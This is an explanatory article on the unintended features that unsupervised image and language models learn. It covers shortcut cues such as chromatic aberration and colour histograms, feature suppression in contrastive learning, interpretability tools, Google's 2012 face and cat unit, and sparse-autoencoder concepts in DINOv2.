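# Unintended patterns in large unsupervised models, and what the models come to attend to

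## What unsupervised training rewards, and how learned features are found

Unsupervised learning trains a model on data without human-assigned labels. Supervised training adjusts an image classifier until its outputs match the labels that people chose for a large set of photographs. An unsupervised model gets only the photographs or text, along with a task that a computer can build from the data automatically, such as filling in a hidden part, predicting the next word, or picking out which two pictures came from the same original. Researchers usually want the model's representation, the list of numbers into which it turns each input, rather than its performance on the task itself. They can reuse the representation for other jobs, called downstream tasks, such as recognising objects or sorting medical scans, which then need far fewer labels.

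Most large models of text and images now start with unsupervised training. The difficulty is that nobody specifies what the representation should contain. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) asked how anyone could write an objective that makes a representation capture objects when no object has a label. Training keeps whatever regularities lower the error, including some that nobody wanted or thought of.

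A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, either in a single unit (one number in a layer of the network, often called a neuron) or in a weighted combination of many units, called a direction. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, use "shortcut" for spurious rules that do well in training but fail to generalise. Many unintended features are sound and useful, so not all of them are shortcuts.

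### Three training objectives

Training lowers a single number, the loss, which measures the model's error. For each small batch of data, the computer works out how a slight change to each of the model's weights would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most of the models relevant here use one of three losses.

In reconstruction, the model sees part of an input, or a squeezed version of all of it, and has to produce the rest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, give the loss for the masked autoencoder, a common image model of this type, essentially as

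$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\| x_{\text{hidden}} - g(f(x_{\text{visible}})) \|^2$$

where $f$ is the encoder that makes the representation, $g$ is a decoder that turns it back into pixels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and over random choices of what to hide. Every hidden pixel counts equally.

Language models use next-token prediction. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model then gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The loss is the average surprise at the token that really came next:

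$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit.

The third loss is contrastive, and works by matching. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by cropping at random, shifting the colours and blurring. For one copy $i$, the network has to find the other copy $j$ among all the remaining copies in the batch:

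$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's output for copy $i$, sim is cosine similarity (1 when two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated), and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close wrong matches from distant ones. Minimizing the loss is like answering a multiple-choice question with thousands of options.

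*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI, describes CLIP, which replaces the second copy with a caption. One encoder handles images and another handles text. Given $N$ images and their $N$ captions, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs. The loss is the average of the losses on two matching problems, finding the caption for each image and finding the image for each caption. Radford and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768.

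Researchers disagree about whether this last kind of training counts as unsupervised. Radford and colleagues list four earlier methods that learn from images paired with text, which their inventors called unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively. Radford and colleagues use the term "natural language supervision" themselves. Later, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) treats CLIP's matching task as unsupervised. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a report on an image model that Meta trained without captions, classes CLIP as weakly supervised because its annotations come from data attached to the images. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) uses the label "language-supervised".

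There are reasonable grounds for disagreeing about whether training on image-caption pairs is unsupervised. People wrote the captions, and what they chose to mention determines what the loss rewards. Training on two crops of one photograph doesn't depend on human descriptions in this way. But nobody wrote the captions as training targets, or went through them to decide which visual properties a model should learn. This second point seems to matter more for the question of unintended features, and it favours the broad sense of "unsupervised", which includes both self-supervised training and training on image-caption pairs.

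### Why networks learn cues that nobody wanted

None of the three formulas has a term for meaning, so training rewards a cue only according to how much it lowers the loss, whether the cue is a rule of grammar, the shape of a dog, or dust on the lens.

In next-token prediction, a regularity in the text, such as the writer's evident bad mood, might raise the probability of the right word from 0.20 to 0.25. The surprise then drops from $-\log_2 0.20 = 2.32$ bits to $-\log_2 0.25 = 2.00$ bits, a reduction of 0.32 bits each time the regularity applies. If it applies once in a thousand tokens, the average loss falls by about 0.0003 bits. A small model can usually reduce its loss more by using its units for other patterns, but a large model trained for long enough can learn a great many regularities with gains this small.

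There is some evidence that models learn rarer regularities only at larger sizes. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for more than 100 features in seven language models, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest. Some features had a unit of their own only in the larger models. But others split into finer features as the models grew, and many stayed the same or appeared somewhat at random, so size is far from a complete explanation.

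The effect is larger in contrastive training. In a batch with 1,024 candidates for each image, a network with no information gives each candidate probability 1/1,024, so its loss is ln 1,024, or about 6.9 (this literature mostly uses natural logarithms). Suppose the network then learns to detect overall colour, which sorts images into 256 equally common groups and always puts both copies of an image in the same group. About 4 of the 1,023 wrong candidates will share the right one's colour by chance. The network now has to guess among only about 5 candidates, and its loss falls to ln 5, or about 1.6. Colour alone has removed more than three quarters of the loss, although the network still can't distinguish objects as different as a dog and a lorry.

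Training still somewhat rewards identifying the object, since that would help separate the last five. But measuring the colour a little more finely would also help, and is probably the easier change.

Using a bigger batch can get around this problem, but it takes a lot of computation. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which popularised this loss under the name InfoNCE, proves that the two matching items share at least $\ln N - L$ of information, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $L$ is the best achievable loss. In the example that gives 6.9 − 1.6 = 5.3, slightly under the ln 256 = 5.5 that colour carries. Since the loss can't go below zero, it can register at most $\ln N$ of shared information, and an easily learned cue can account for most of that. For the loss that remains after the model uses colour to be as large as the loss was before, the batch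 would need 256 times as many candidates, about 262,000. Each additional bit of colour information doubles that number.

Better optimisation doesn't ensure that the network learns the object either. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) includes a proof that an encoder can minimise InfoNCE perfectly and still suppress a feature. An encoder suppresses a feature when it spreads images over its output space in the same way whatever value the feature takes, so the output holds no trace of it. The analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to make the wrong candidates match the right one on the feature the network would otherwise rely on. If all the candidates have the same shape, shape can't identify the match, and the network has to learn colour.

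### Colour fringes, 2015

An early real instance comes from Doersch and colleagues. Their network took two square patches from one photograph, each 96 pixels across, and predicted which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first (above, below left, and so on). They hoped this would require recognising things, for example that a patch with a cat's ear goes above a patch with its face. They trained the network on 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, without using the labels.

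The researchers expected shortcuts, such as lines and textures that run from one patch into the next and give away the answer. To prevent these, they left a gap of half a patch width between the two patches and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

It wasn't enough. To check what the network had learned, the researchers took random patches and looked up the patches with the most similar representations. For some, the closest matches came from the same place in other photographs, regardless of content. They traced this to chromatic aberration. A lens bends different wavelengths by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras one colour channel, commonly green, is shrunk towards the centre of the image relative to the others. This gives edges faint green and magenta fringes whose direction and width depend on where the edges lie in the image. A network that detects these fringes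 can infer roughly where each patch came from, and therefore the patches' relative position, without recognising any objects.

To show that the cue was learnable, Doersch and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the absolute position of a patch. The network was not very accurate over all images, but on the best 10% its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

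Their first fix takes out the green-magenta part of every pixel. With $a = [-1, 2, -1]$ as the green-magenta axis in red, green and blue values, they multiplied each pixel by

$$B = I - \frac{a^{T}a}{a\,a^{T}}$$

The first fix turns a pure green pixel (0, 1, 0) into the grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and leaves grey pixels unchanged. After this fix, the position error on the best 10% of images rose to 0.321. A cruder alternative drops two of the three colour channels from each patch at random and replaces them with faint noise.

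The gap between 0.255 and 0.371 overstates the effect somewhat, because picking the images on which a network does best will make it appear better than chance even if it has learned little. The rise to 0.321 is better evidence, because the fix changes almost nothing that a person can see and still removes more than half of the advantage. The remaining advantage may come from selection, some remaining fringe, or real image content (sky tends to be at the top). The nearest-neighbour matches also show that the original network's representation contained the cue, and that the cue was not merely available to a network trained to find it.

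With the fixes, the method did well for its time. The network chose the right position out of eight 38.4% of the time, about as often as people do, compared with 12.5% by chance. As a starting point for object detection on a standard benchmark, it scored 46.3 with dropped channels and 45.7 with the colour projection. Random weights scored 39.8, and a network trained on ImageNet's labels scored 54.2. The comparison does not include a network trained without either fix, so it does not measure how much the fringes harmed the representation.

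Both remedies also discard real colour information. A follow-up, *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017), tried to keep more of it by separating brightness from colour and blurring only the colour, on the grounds that human vision is fairly insensitive to fine colour detail.

### Easy features that suppress hard ones

Colour raised a simpler problem five years later in SimCLR, which trains a network to match two crops of the same photograph. Such crops usually share a similar mix of colours. Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of pixel intensity for crops of different images and found that the histograms alone were enough to tell the images apart. They conjectured that a network could solve the matching task this way, and made strong random colour distortion part of the method.

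The conjecture has decent support. As colour distortion went from weak to full strength, a simple classifier trained on the finished representation to name ImageNet's categories rose in accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. If distortion simply improved training in general, the supervised network should have improved too. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody in that experiment looked inside the network for a colour histogram. Colour distortion also isn't enough by itself. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites SimCLR's figures of 56.3% for cropping with colour distortion and only 18.8% for colour distortion without cropping.

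A second leak in SimCLR came from the way training was split across processors, not from the images. The two copies of an image were always on the same processor. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages over each processor's share of the batch, and those averages can reveal which copies belong together. Chen and colleagues closed the leak by averaging over all the processors.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured this effect in a controlled experiment in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. They put two handwritten digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 pixels across, and enlarged the second in steps from 20 to 80. When the digits were the same size, a classifier on SimCLR's representation read the first correctly 98.7% of the time. When the second was 80 pixels across, accuracy fell to 20.3%, compared with 16.5% for an untrained network. A supervised network stayed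 at 99%. With a lower temperature, SimCLR's accuracy still fell, but only to 39.9%.

In another test, researchers added extra channels to each image that held a random number, using the same number for both copies of the image. A few bits of this number were enough to ruin what the network learned from the picture itself. Changing the batch size or switching to another contrastive loss did not help. The same bits hardly affected a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input.

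Wang and colleagues tried the idea again in 2026 on more ordinary photographs, pasting a different random patch over a ninth of each picture. On STL-10, SimCLR's accuracy fell by 60 points to 10%, which is no better than guessing among the set's ten categories. The masked autoencoder, which had been much less accurate than SimCLR on the clean pictures, went from 55.5% to 56.1%. They also trained decoders to redraw the pictures, and could recover only the patch from SimCLR's representation.

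The two methods used different kinds of network, so this is only a loose comparison of objectives. The earlier test with random bits controlled for this better and gave the same result. This is because a patch in the corner helps a reconstruction model reproduce only that corner, while a matching model can use the patch alone to find the match. Reconstruction has its own problems, however. Doersch and colleagues criticized it in 2015 for struggling with low-level detail such as random texture, which fills many pixels and means little.

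All of these experiments use an easy cue planted by hand. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) reports a case where ordinary data supplied one. Tonmoy added a large amount of recorded speech to the training data of a model that matches sound clips to captions. The model's accuracy at spotting spoken keywords rose from 13% to 89%, but its accuracy at recognising the speaker's emotion fell from 35% to 21%.

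Adding 29,428 clips with captions that name an emotion changed the emotion score by less than a tenth of a point. Adding 7,442 clips in which actors speak the same twelve sentences in different moods raised emotion recognition to 51%, but lowered the keyword score by five points. A caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" names a mood, but the model can match it to the right clip from the ducks alone. When all the actors speak the same sentences, tone of voice is most of what distinguishes one clip from another.

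To rule out other differences between the two collections, Tonmoy kept the larger one's audio and simplified its captions until emotion was what distinguished one caption from another. The emotion score rose by 8.9 points, averaged over three runs. The result comes from a single model, and the gain was smaller on unacted speech, but it closely fits the 2021 proof. A contrastive model learns a property when it cannot separate the candidates without it. In October 2026, *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) still treated suppression as a problem to solve, in a model that diagnoses a leukaemia from images of blood.

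### Tokens and attention heads

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which for an image are small square patches. Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues describe two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers process each token separately, hold about two thirds of the weights, and are where people usually look for individual units with a meaning.

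An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token $i$ with current list $h_i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying $h_i$ by a learned matrix. Then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. In a language model the sums run only over token $i$ and the tokens before it. The first formula is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

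Attention weights show how much of each token's value the head passed on, but not what the value contained or whether any later layer used it. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token offers useful information, which helps explain why many models give heavy weight to the first token.

### Why one unit may respond to unrelated things

Some units seem to stand for a single feature, but not all do. Gurnee and colleagues found units in the middle layers of language models that respond to general properties of the text, such as being Python code. In the early layers, they mostly found units that each respond to many unrelated word sequences. The model represents a phrase such as "social security" through a combination of several of these units.

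The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has units. For example, a layer with two units can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for a feature is the sum of the two units' values, each multiplied by the matching number in the feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. A rectifier, a common component that sets negative numbers to zero, changes each −0.5 to 0, so all three readings are correct. If two features are present at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well when features are rare and seldom coincide, which is true of most particular phrases and objects.

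The first unit takes the value 1 for one feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it reacts to all three, even if they are unrelated. Anyone who tries to name it from examples will either be confused or name it after the strongest feature and miss the others. Gurnee and colleagues are cautious even about their cleaner units, because showing that a unit responds to exactly one thing would require ruling out everything else. They think firm conclusions of that kind are still out of reach.

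### The tools and what they can prove

The simplest way to study a unit is to run a large dataset through the model and look at the inputs that activate the unit most. These most-activating examples depend on the dataset, and they leave out the unit's behaviour at middling values, where most of its activity may lie. A person also has to guess what the examples have in common. If every top example shows a fish in somebody's hands, the unit may respond to fish, to hands, or to both.

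A synthesised optimal input gets round the dataset. Starting from noise, a computer adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the unit's value $a(x)$, usually with a penalty $R(x)$ on unnatural images:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x\; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

Photographs that show hands and fish together can leave unclear which of the two a unit responds to. An image optimized to excite the unit can settle this because it doesn't have to include both. But the result depends a good deal on the penalty used in the optimization, and one image shows only one way of exciting a unit that may have several. The method is harder to apply to text because tokens don't change in small steps.

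Probes, by contrast, test for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained with labels on the model's frozen representation. The accuracy figures for SimCLR above are all probe results. High accuracy on new data shows that a simple classifier can read the information from the representation, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form too complex for the probe to read.

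The choice of examples also affects what a probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues consider a probe for "is a politician". If the contrasting examples are random words, the probe may only find "is a person", and if all the examples are names, it cannot separate a unit for politicians from a unit for anything political. They restrict the probe to a few units, sometimes one, so that it is less able to fit accidental patterns. They also examine its errors, because a unit that fires on nearly all the right cases and on many wrong ones probably represents something broader than the label, or several things.

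Heatmaps explain one output at a time by dividing it among the parts of the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Kauffmann and colleagues build on, works backwards through the network and gives each pixel a share. Their version for unsupervised models divides up the similarity between two images, giving each share to a pair of places, one in each image. Unlike probes, heatmaps don't require a hypothesis beforehand, but they show only where the relevant parts of the input are. For the colour fringes of 2015, a heatmap might well have highlighted the edges of objects, and a viewer could easily have concluded that the network was recognising outlines. Kauffmann and colleagues partly address this problem in another application by dividing an output among coarse and fine detail as well as among pixels.

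Interfering with part of a model is a better way to find out whether the model uses it. In ablation, a researcher removes a unit, direction or attention head by setting it to zero or to its average value, then measures what changes. If performance drops on one kind of input and holds on the rest, the model was relying on that part for that kind of input. Ablation can mislead in two ways. Other parts may carry the same information, so performance may not change even though the model normally uses the part that was removed. The damage may also come from putting the network into a state that never occurred in training, which is why the average is often a safer replacement than zero.

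Shortcuts may also be spread through a network, with no single part that could be removed to eliminate them. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained image classifiers on pictures with planted cues, then swapped blocks of layers between training on clean pictures and training on doctored ones. No single block accounted for the damage. Shallow layers mostly learned the planted cue, and deeper layers mostly lost the features that work on clean pictures. Their networks were supervised, so the result may not apply to unsupervised models.

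Steering is the opposite intervention. While the model runs, a researcher sets a unit to a chosen value, or adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activations,

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

and watches the output. If text turns from praise to complaint as $\alpha$ goes from positive to negative, the direction can control that property. Whether the model uses it in the same way when left alone is a separate question, especially if the effect needs an $\alpha$ far outside the normal range.

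The newest of these tools is a response to superposition. If single units mix several features, one can try to learn the separate directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on the activations $h$ of the first:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad L = \|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

ReLU is the rectifier from the example above. The list $f$ is usually much longer than $h$, and each entry stands for one candidate feature, whose direction is the matching column of $W_d$. The first part of the loss demands a faithful copy of the activations. The second charges for every active entry, so that a few features have to explain each input. (The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length. Otherwise shrinking $f$ and enlarging $W_d$ would get round the charge.)

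This method also learns by reconstruction without labels, so there is the same uncertainty about what training will reward. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, a different $\lambda$ gives a different list of features, and the reconstruction always loses some of the original activation. Researchers have used the method to extract large numbers of readable features from current language models. They must still name each feature, usually from the examples that activate it most, and use ablation or steering before they can say that the model relies on it.

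## Google's 2012 network: faces, cats and a pattern without a name

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford (2012) wanted to know whether a "grandmother neuron" could come from unlabelled images alone. This is an informal term for a brain cell that responds to a single kind of object, or even a single person. Most unsupervised methods of the time had learned only simple features such as edges and blobs. The group trained a network on unlabelled frames from YouTube, then searched its units for one that responded to faces. They found one, as well as others that responded to cats and human bodies.

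### Three stages that rebuild their input

The training data were 10 million colour images of 200 by 200 pixels, each taken from a different video. To estimate how common faces were, Le and colleagues ran a standard face detector over 100,000 random patches. It marked fewer than 3% of them as faces.

The network had three identical stages of three layers each. In the filtering layer, each unit computed a weighted sum over a small window of the stage's input, 18 pixels across. The pooling layer combined the outputs of neighbouring filters by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The contrast layer subtracted the local average and divided by the local strength, so faint and bold patterns of the same shape gave similar values. The network learned separate filters for each position, whereas many image networks reuse the same filters at every position. It had a billion weights, about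 a hundred times as many as other large networks of the time.

Each stage is a kind of sparse autoencoder, with this objective:

$$r=W_1^{T}x,\qquad L=\sum_{x}\Big(\|x-W_2\,r\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\sqrt{\epsilon+h\sum_{f\in P_j}r_f^{2}}\Big)$$

Here $x$ is one input to the stage, $W_1$ holds the filters, $r$ lists their responses, and $W_2$ turns the responses back into a copy of the input. The first term is the error in that copy, and minimizing it stops the filters from discarding too much of the input.

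The second term penalizes activity in the pools. $P_j$ is the set of filters in pool $j$, $h$ is a fixed weight, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\lambda$, which was 0.1, scales the penalty. Suppose $h$ is 1 and two filters each respond with strength 1. The penalty is about 1 + 1 = 2 if they belong to different pools and about √2 ≈ 1.41 if they share one. Training therefore tends to put filters that respond together into the same pool. The pool's value then stays fairly steady when a pattern shifts or tilts a little and the response passes from one filter to its neighbour.

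Training minimised the sum of the three stages' objectives. It took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Five copies of the network, each spread across 169 machines, trained on different portions of the data and sent their weight changes to central servers without waiting for one another.

The objective has no term for faces, and Le and colleagues do not explain why a unit came to respond to them. A plausible reason is that faces are common in YouTube videos and all have much the same layout, so the network needs little capacity to store the pattern.

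### How Le and colleagues found the face unit

Training did not label what each unit detected, so Le and colleagues needed labelled images to find a face unit. They assembled 37,000 test images, 13,026 of faces and the rest of random objects from ImageNet, and resized them to fit the area of input covered by a top-layer unit. For each unit, they recorded the lowest and highest activation, placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between them, and counted how often the rule "face if above the threshold" was correct. They kept the most accurate threshold for each unit, then selected the most accurate unit.

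That unit was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would have been right 64.8% of the time, because most of the images had no face. The unit made about 6,800 mistakes, compared with 13,026 for always answering "no face".

They repeated the search with 10,000 cat faces and with 13,026 human bodies, keeping the proportion of positive images the same. The figures below give accuracy as a percentage. Some of the cat and body figures differ by up to 0.6 percentage points from one part of the paper to another.

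| Classifier | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit, random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| K-means | 72.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Best unit after training | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

Each linear filter is a random patch from the training images, and its score for a test image is the similarity between the two. K-means sorts images into 30,000 groups by resemblance. Both do fairly well on faces, so a good part of the task needs no deep network. Ordinary deep autoencoders with the same computing resources reached only 72.3%, so scale was not enough without the right architecture. Removing the contrast layers lowered the face score of Google's network to 78.5%.

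In the most informative control, Le and colleagues used the face detector to remove every training image in which it found a face, then retrained the network. The best unit then scored 72.5%. So a little over half of the original unit's advantage over always answering "no face" depended on seeing faces in training. The rest came from features the network can also learn from other images. Removing the faces also removed much of what appears with them, such as hair and shoulders, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the face itself.

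### How much the score proves

Le and colleagues chose the unit and its threshold on the same images that they used to report its accuracy. With many units to choose from, one will look good by luck. The random-weights control mostly addresses this concern, because they ran the same search on the same architecture before training. Choosing the best unit raised accuracy by 2.2 points in the untrained network, compared with 16.9 points after training.

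Even those 2.2 points may not be entirely due to chance. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random weights to AlexNet, an image network. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, including when the faces came from other image collections. When they generated images to activate these units strongly, the results also looked like faces.

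This weakens one piece of the 2012 evidence. Le and colleagues also synthesised the input that most activated their unit, got a ghostly face, and took it as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept. If an untrained unit can respond most strongly to a face-like image, such an image is not evidence of learning. The gap between 67.0% and 81.7% is much better evidence.

It is harder to tell whether "face" is the right name. The faces came from one collection of photographs and the other objects from another, so a unit could score well by responding to any difference between the collections, such as how the photographer framed the subject. The drop in score after faces were removed from training is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. The body results are too, because their positive and negative images came from the same benchmark and the unit still beat the best linear filter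 by 8.6 points.

Le and colleagues also moved, resized and rotated a small set of faces and found that the unit's average response stayed strong. This rules out a template tied to one position, but a unit that detects a pale oval with dark spots in the upper half might respond the same way.

The unit's accuracy on a test set with 35% faces is also a poor guide to how it behaves on ordinary images. Suppose it detects 81.7% of faces and wrongly fires on 18.3% of other images. (The paper doesn't give this breakdown.) In a collection where 3% of images are faces, only about one in eight of the images that activate it would be a face.

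Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found the same problem in networks trained with labels. One unit in AlexNet looked like a detector for monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the set did not activate it, and more than 99% of the images above the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms were not monarchs. Gale and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. Everything Le and colleagues measured would also fit a unit that responds to some unknown feature more common in faces than in other images.

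They also did not test whether the network uses the unit, for example by removing it. They tested the representation as a whole by adding a classifier on top and training the entire network further on ImageNet's labels. It reached 15.8% accuracy across 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result. Dean and Ng (2012) described this as a 70% relative improvement in Google's announcement of the work, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, and credited it to unlabelled data.

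Only about a third of the gain, 2.2 points, came from the unlabelled data. The same network reached 13.6% without any unsupervised training, so the rest came from the architecture and the labelled training. Unlabelled data made a bigger difference with 10,000 categories, raising accuracy from 16.1%, just below the earlier record of 16.7%, to 19.2%. This network also differed slightly from the one with the cat unit, because its unlabelled data included ImageNet pictures as well as YouTube frames.

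### A cross between an ottoman and a goat

The cat unit made the work famous but was not much of a surprise, since the team, according to Dean and Ng, expected the network to learn common objects from the videos. Le and colleagues tested for cats and bodies because both are common on YouTube, and they had to assemble a set of cat pictures before they could find the unit. The cat unit was unintended only in the sense that nobody had specifically trained the network to detect cats.

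Nobody seems to have listed everything the network had learned to detect. In a remark quoted in Gizmodo's *Google's artificial brain loves to watch cat videos*, Dean told the *New York Times* that there were probably other units for side views of cats. The Los Angeles Times' *Google's artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats* mentioned faces, body parts "and probably other images as well".

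More than four years later, Lewis-Kraus (2016) wrote in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a long article for the *New York Times Magazine*, that the same network also favoured a pattern resembling something between an ottoman and a goat. He gave it one sentence, with no source or picture, and the 2012 paper doesn't mention it. He interviewed both Le and Dean, so one of them may well have described the pattern to him, but the anecdote is weak evidence.

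If the pattern was real, it has at least three possible explanations. The unit might have responded to two unrelated things, as one would expect from superposition. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes units in a later image network that react to several unrelated concepts. Or the unit might have stood for one sensible property that English has no word for, such as a low padded body on four short legs. Or the synthesis might have failed, since Le and colleagues warn that it can get stuck short of the true optimum. The real images that activated the unit most strongly would probably show which explanation is right, but nobody has published them.

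The method of 2012 could not have turned up such a unit. For a category with labels $y_i$ on $n$ test images, the search computes

$$\text{score}(y)=\max_{u,\,t}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,(a_u(x_i)>t)=y_i\,\big]$$

where $a_u(x_i)$ is the activation of unit $u$ on image $i$, $t$ is the threshold, and the bracket counts 1 when the unit's answer matches the label. Without labels there is nothing to compute, and nobody has a collection of pictures labelled "ottoman-goat". A unit devoted to that pattern would enter the searches for faces, cats and bodies, score close to 64.8% in each, and look the same as a unit that responds to nothing in particular.

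Le and colleagues also looked at images, but only for units that the search had already picked, and they drew the most-activating examples from the labelled test sets. The pictures for the body unit are all black and white because that test set was. To find an unnamed pattern, someone has to start with a unit, find the images that activate it most in a broad, unsorted set, and then ask what those images have in common.

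### Searching without a list of categories

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a search of this kind on DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels or captions. DINOv2 is trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network, both for whole images and for hidden patches. It represents an image with 256 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, a class token that summarises the image, and four "registers", which are spare tokens for information about the whole image.

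Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens of 1.4 million ImageNet images. It learned 32,000 directions, which they call concepts, and could use only about eight of them to rebuild each token. The rebuilt tokens reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the originals.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 several times, changing only the random starting point. After they paired the directions from different runs as well as possible, the average similarity was only about 0.54, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. So they added a constraint that every direction must be an average of real activations. With a slightly relaxed version of this constraint, the similarity rose to 0.93.

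Agreement between runs doesn't make a dictionary correct, but in a separate test on collages of known objects, the constrained versions identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for a standard one. The same work also found concepts that no list of categories would include, such as one for the shadows of dogs and one that responds to barbers but not to their clients.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* found that for several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three concepts that mattered most to a classifier was active all over the image except on the animal. No everyday word described this, so the researchers named such concepts "Elsewhere".

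These concepts are active on the grass around a rabbit but depend mostly on the animal itself. To test whether they were a shortcut that detects the backgrounds in which rabbits usually appear, Fel and colleagues covered random parts of each picture in 8,000 different ways and recorded how the concept's activation changed. Covering the rabbit had the largest effect, and it removed the activation on the surrounding grass too. An ordinary heatmap of where the concept is active would therefore mislead, because it would highlight the grass.

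They interpret this as a learned negation, roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". The masking test establishes the "there is a rabbit" part well. The "but not here" part is less certain, because the autoencoder may have produced it. The autoencoder describes each patch with only about eight concepts. On the rabbit's ear, these are used up on ear, fur and outline, while a patch of plain grass has room left for "this picture contains a rabbit". That would produce the same map even if DINOv2 had not learned a negation.

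They also suggest that the arrangement is useful, since the classifier averages over all the patches and can still recognise a partly hidden animal. This may explain why the classifier relies on these concepts, but it doesn't explain why training produced them, because DINOv2 learned its representation without that classifier.

Other tasks used other concepts from the dictionary. The 50 most important concepts for dividing an image into regions all lay along outlines, such as those of animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. To study depth estimation, Fel and colleagues blurred, filtered and warped the images to see which concepts reacted. Although the model had been given no information about distance, they found three main groups of concepts, which responded to converging lines, shadows and changes in texture. Many concepts responded to more than one of these cues.

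The researchers found all of these by ranking concepts according to their weight in a labelled task. The dictionary needed no labels, but nobody can study 32,000 concepts one at a time, so researchers need some rule for choosing which to examine. Ranking by task brings back a little of the 2012 problem, because it misses any concept that helps with none of the chosen tasks.

Fel and colleagues also sorted the concepts by where in the token sequence they were active, which doesn't require categories. Some were active only at the left edge or only at the bottom, whatever the picture showed, and three of these position concepts were active across the whole dataset. The network of 2015 had to infer position from colour fringes, but a transformer receives it as part of its input. Hundreds of other concepts appeared only on the register tokens and responded to properties of the whole photograph,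 such as motion blur, lighting style, light rippling through water, or wide-angle lens distortion.

As with any probe, the rankings by task show what a classifier reads from the representation, and not what DINOv2 itself uses.

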